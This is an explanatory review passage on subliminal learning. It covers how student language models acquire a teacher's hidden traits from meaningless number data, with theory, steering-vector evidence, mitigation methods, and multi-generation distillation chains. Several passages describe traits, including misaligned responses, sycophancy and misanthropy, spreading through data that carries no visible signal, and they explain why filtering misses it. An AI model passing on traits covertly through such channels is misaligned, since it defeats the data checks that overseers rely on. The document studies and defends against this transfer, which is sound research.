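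Suppose a tiny model has two weights, u and v. Its preference score for owls is u + 2v, and its number output is u − v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u by 0.1 and v by 0.2, because v has twice the effect on the score. The teacher's owl score rises by 0.5 and its number output falls by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only to match the teacher's number output. To lower its output by 0.1, training reduces u by 0.05 and raises v by 0.05. The student's owl score rises by 0.05, although it was never trained on owls.

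A student from another base model might instead have u + v as its number output. It would lower both weights by 0.05 to match the teacher, which would reduce its liking for owls by 0.15.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs the student copies. The teacher's outputs change by JΔ. A student that starts from the same weights and reduces its squared error takes a step of ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

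Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step, the student's step therefore moves it toward the trait or, at worst, leaves the trait unchanged. With different starting weights, the student has a different J and the guarantee disappears.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a more detailed version for networks with two separate sets of outputs. But the guarantee covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested later steps on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher trained on digits, while the student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images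 of random noise. The student still recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The gradient for copying the extra outputs and the gradient for recognizing digits were positively aligned on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed this alignment from every update, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs just as well. In this network, at least, a very weak alignment causes the transfer by adding up over many steps.

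### One direction in the teacher

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it favour cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student mostly learns one such vector from its teacher.

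They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared, even though the cat prompt was still there. When they added the vector to a model without the cat prompt, students trained on that model's numbers picked up the trait.

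They found a similar vector in the student by comparing its activations before and after training. Adding this vector to an untrained copy made the copy favour the trait. Resetting the student's activations along the vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait, which suggests that the vector explains most of the trait but not all of it.

This account also helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make Qwen2.5-7B favour those animals. Students trained on numbers from the corresponding teachers did not acquire the preference either. The vectors seem specific to each model. Adding OLMo's own trait vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen teachers with the same traits.

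The main limitation of these experiments is that most use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In all three open-weight models that Blank and colleagues checked, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* treats this as a sign that LoRA creates the effect, while Blank and colleagues think full training makes it too weak to notice. The results for GPT models don't settle the question, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

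### Emerald and green

The student doesn't always learn exactly the trait its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers that each preferred one of 30 colours, and measured how the students' probability of naming each of the 30 changed. They did the same for animals and cities. A teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

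In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. This is still evidence of transfer, because each trait had 29 competitors, and random gains would put one of them ahead 97% of the time. Gains were also larger among related traits in all 30 settings that Zhao and Zhong tested, so the students learned roughly the teacher's trait.

A move from emerald to green could be a pull toward a more typical colour. Green's popularity alone can't explain the move, because Zhao and Zhong measured each gain relative to the student's original preferences. The evidence for such a pull would be more convincing if a preference for emerald became a preference for green over several generations, while a preference for green stayed the same.

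### Reducing the transfer

Filtering data by meaning doesn't remove a signal that has no visible meaning. Yanagisawa and colleagues instead used a method they call liminal training, which penalizes the student for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty is strongest in the first pass through the data and then fades to zero, which in effect strengthens the student's prior early in training. A penalty applied only late in training worked less well.

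Liminal training reduced the average rise in students' preference for the teacher's favorite animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 with number sequences, and from 3.32 to 0.85 with written solutions to mathematics problems. The students still gained almost as much in mathematics (22.2 points instead of 23.0). Paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers gave less consistent results. But liminal training barely helped in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, where it reduced accuracy from 55% to 49%. It delayed the transfer, which then sped up as the penalty faded.

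Liu, Dong and colleagues penalized only large movements along a direction associated with the trait. This lowered the share of misaligned responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task. But the developer has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method meant to avoid this requirement by averaging the changes that training on different tasks produces. Task-specific changes should cancel out and leave the trait, but the average may still consist mostly of general capabilities.

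### Inheritance in one step, decay over many

In a single distillation, the student moves away from its own defaults and toward its teacher, which is the opposite of drift toward a prior. But the student usually doesn't move all the way, and the shortfall compounds when students become teachers. If every student starts from the same base model and acquires 80% of its teacher's difference from that base, the first student has 80% of the original trait, the second has 64% and the tenth has 11%. The chain therefore drifts back toward the base model's default, even though each student inherits part of the trait from its teacher.

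Xie and Hu's August 2026 review listed whether traits persist over several distillations as an open question. Vo and colleagues have since tested this for one trait. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B until it mentioned owls every time it was asked to choose an animal. This model then wrote 30,000 number sequences, and they trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those that contained only digits and punctuation. They repeated this for ten generations in three separate chains. They also measured how far each model's activations had moved from the base model in the direction of the owl-preferring teachers.

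| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Internal shift, compared with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the chains were moving back toward their default. Each student starts at that default and stays there to the extent that it fails to learn the teacher's trait, so the drift can happen without any active pull toward it. When every student in a chain is trained from the same base model, losing a trait is therefore hard to distinguish from returning to the default.

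The return to the default was also slower and less complete than the answers alone suggest. Without Qwen's usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the internal shift was still there. When Vo and colleagues added those students' shifts to the untrained base model, it mentioned owls in 19% of answers under the same conditions.

Traits probably survive better in these chains than they usually would, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for their high share of number sequences that passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and a teacher with little usable data may pass on nothing.

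*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) followed seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a mystical tone, through text that openly showed them. When every round restarted from the same model, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 rounds. This supports the prediction that a wider bottleneck slows drift, although the trait might still disappear after more rounds.

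Traits rarely grew stronger in these restarted chains. In one set of experiments, which trained models on free-form documents, they did so in 12 of 270 runs. In another set, superstitious optimism grew stronger when the first model trained on 24 examples of it but almost vanished when that model trained on 26.

Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues used preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, and started each round from the previous model's weights. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so every round rewarded the ways the latest model differed from the original. Keeping the weights also contributed by letting these changes accumulate, and some chains reached an extreme version of the trait. When each round restarted from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

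### Mathematical models of longer chains

The same distinction between restarting and continuing appears in theory. In *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) represent a language model only by its probabilities of answering or refusing ordinary and hazardous requests. Each student has its own tendency to answer or refuse, and the teacher's response multiplies the odds that the student will respond the same way.

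Suppose a student on its own would refuse a hazardous request 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the teacher's response multiplies those odds by four if the teacher refuses and divides them by four if it answers. The student then refuses 94% of the time when the teacher refuses and 50% of the time when the teacher answers. If the teacher's refusal rate is r, the student's is 0.94r + 0.50(1 − r).

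If every student starts with the same tendency and the first teacher never refuses, the refusal rate rises to 50%, 72% and 82% in the first three generations and ends at 89%. It also ends at 89% if the first teacher always refuses, so the students' starting tendency determines the endpoint. That endpoint is higher than the 80% they would reach alone. The arithmetic is the same as for the jurors who count the same evidence twice.

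The result changes if each student instead starts as a weakened copy of its teacher, for example because it is smaller. If the teacher's influence is as strong as in this example and the copy loses more than 37.5% of the teacher's tendency, measured in log odds, the chain ends with models that answer half of all requests, whether hazardous or not. If the loss is smaller, the outcome depends on the first teacher. With a loss of 20%, a first teacher that refuses 60% of hazardous requests leads to almost universal refusal, while one that refuses 40% leads to almost none.

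*Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (Du, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier model by the same group, in which teachers have only a weak influence. It adds a case in which the ability to tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones survives only if the first teacher is good enough at it.

Both groups of researchers compared their formulas for answering and refusing with data from real models, but their results for many generations are still predictions. The owl chains are the nearest test, and they don't quite fit the model of Yi and colleagues. That model implies that if every student starts from a base that never mentions owls, the trait should shrink by about the same share each generation. By the internal measure, the trait shrank by about 4.5% per generation between the first and fifth generations, but only 1.5% between the fifth and tenth. Ten generations are too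 few to show whether it would eventually vanish or level off.
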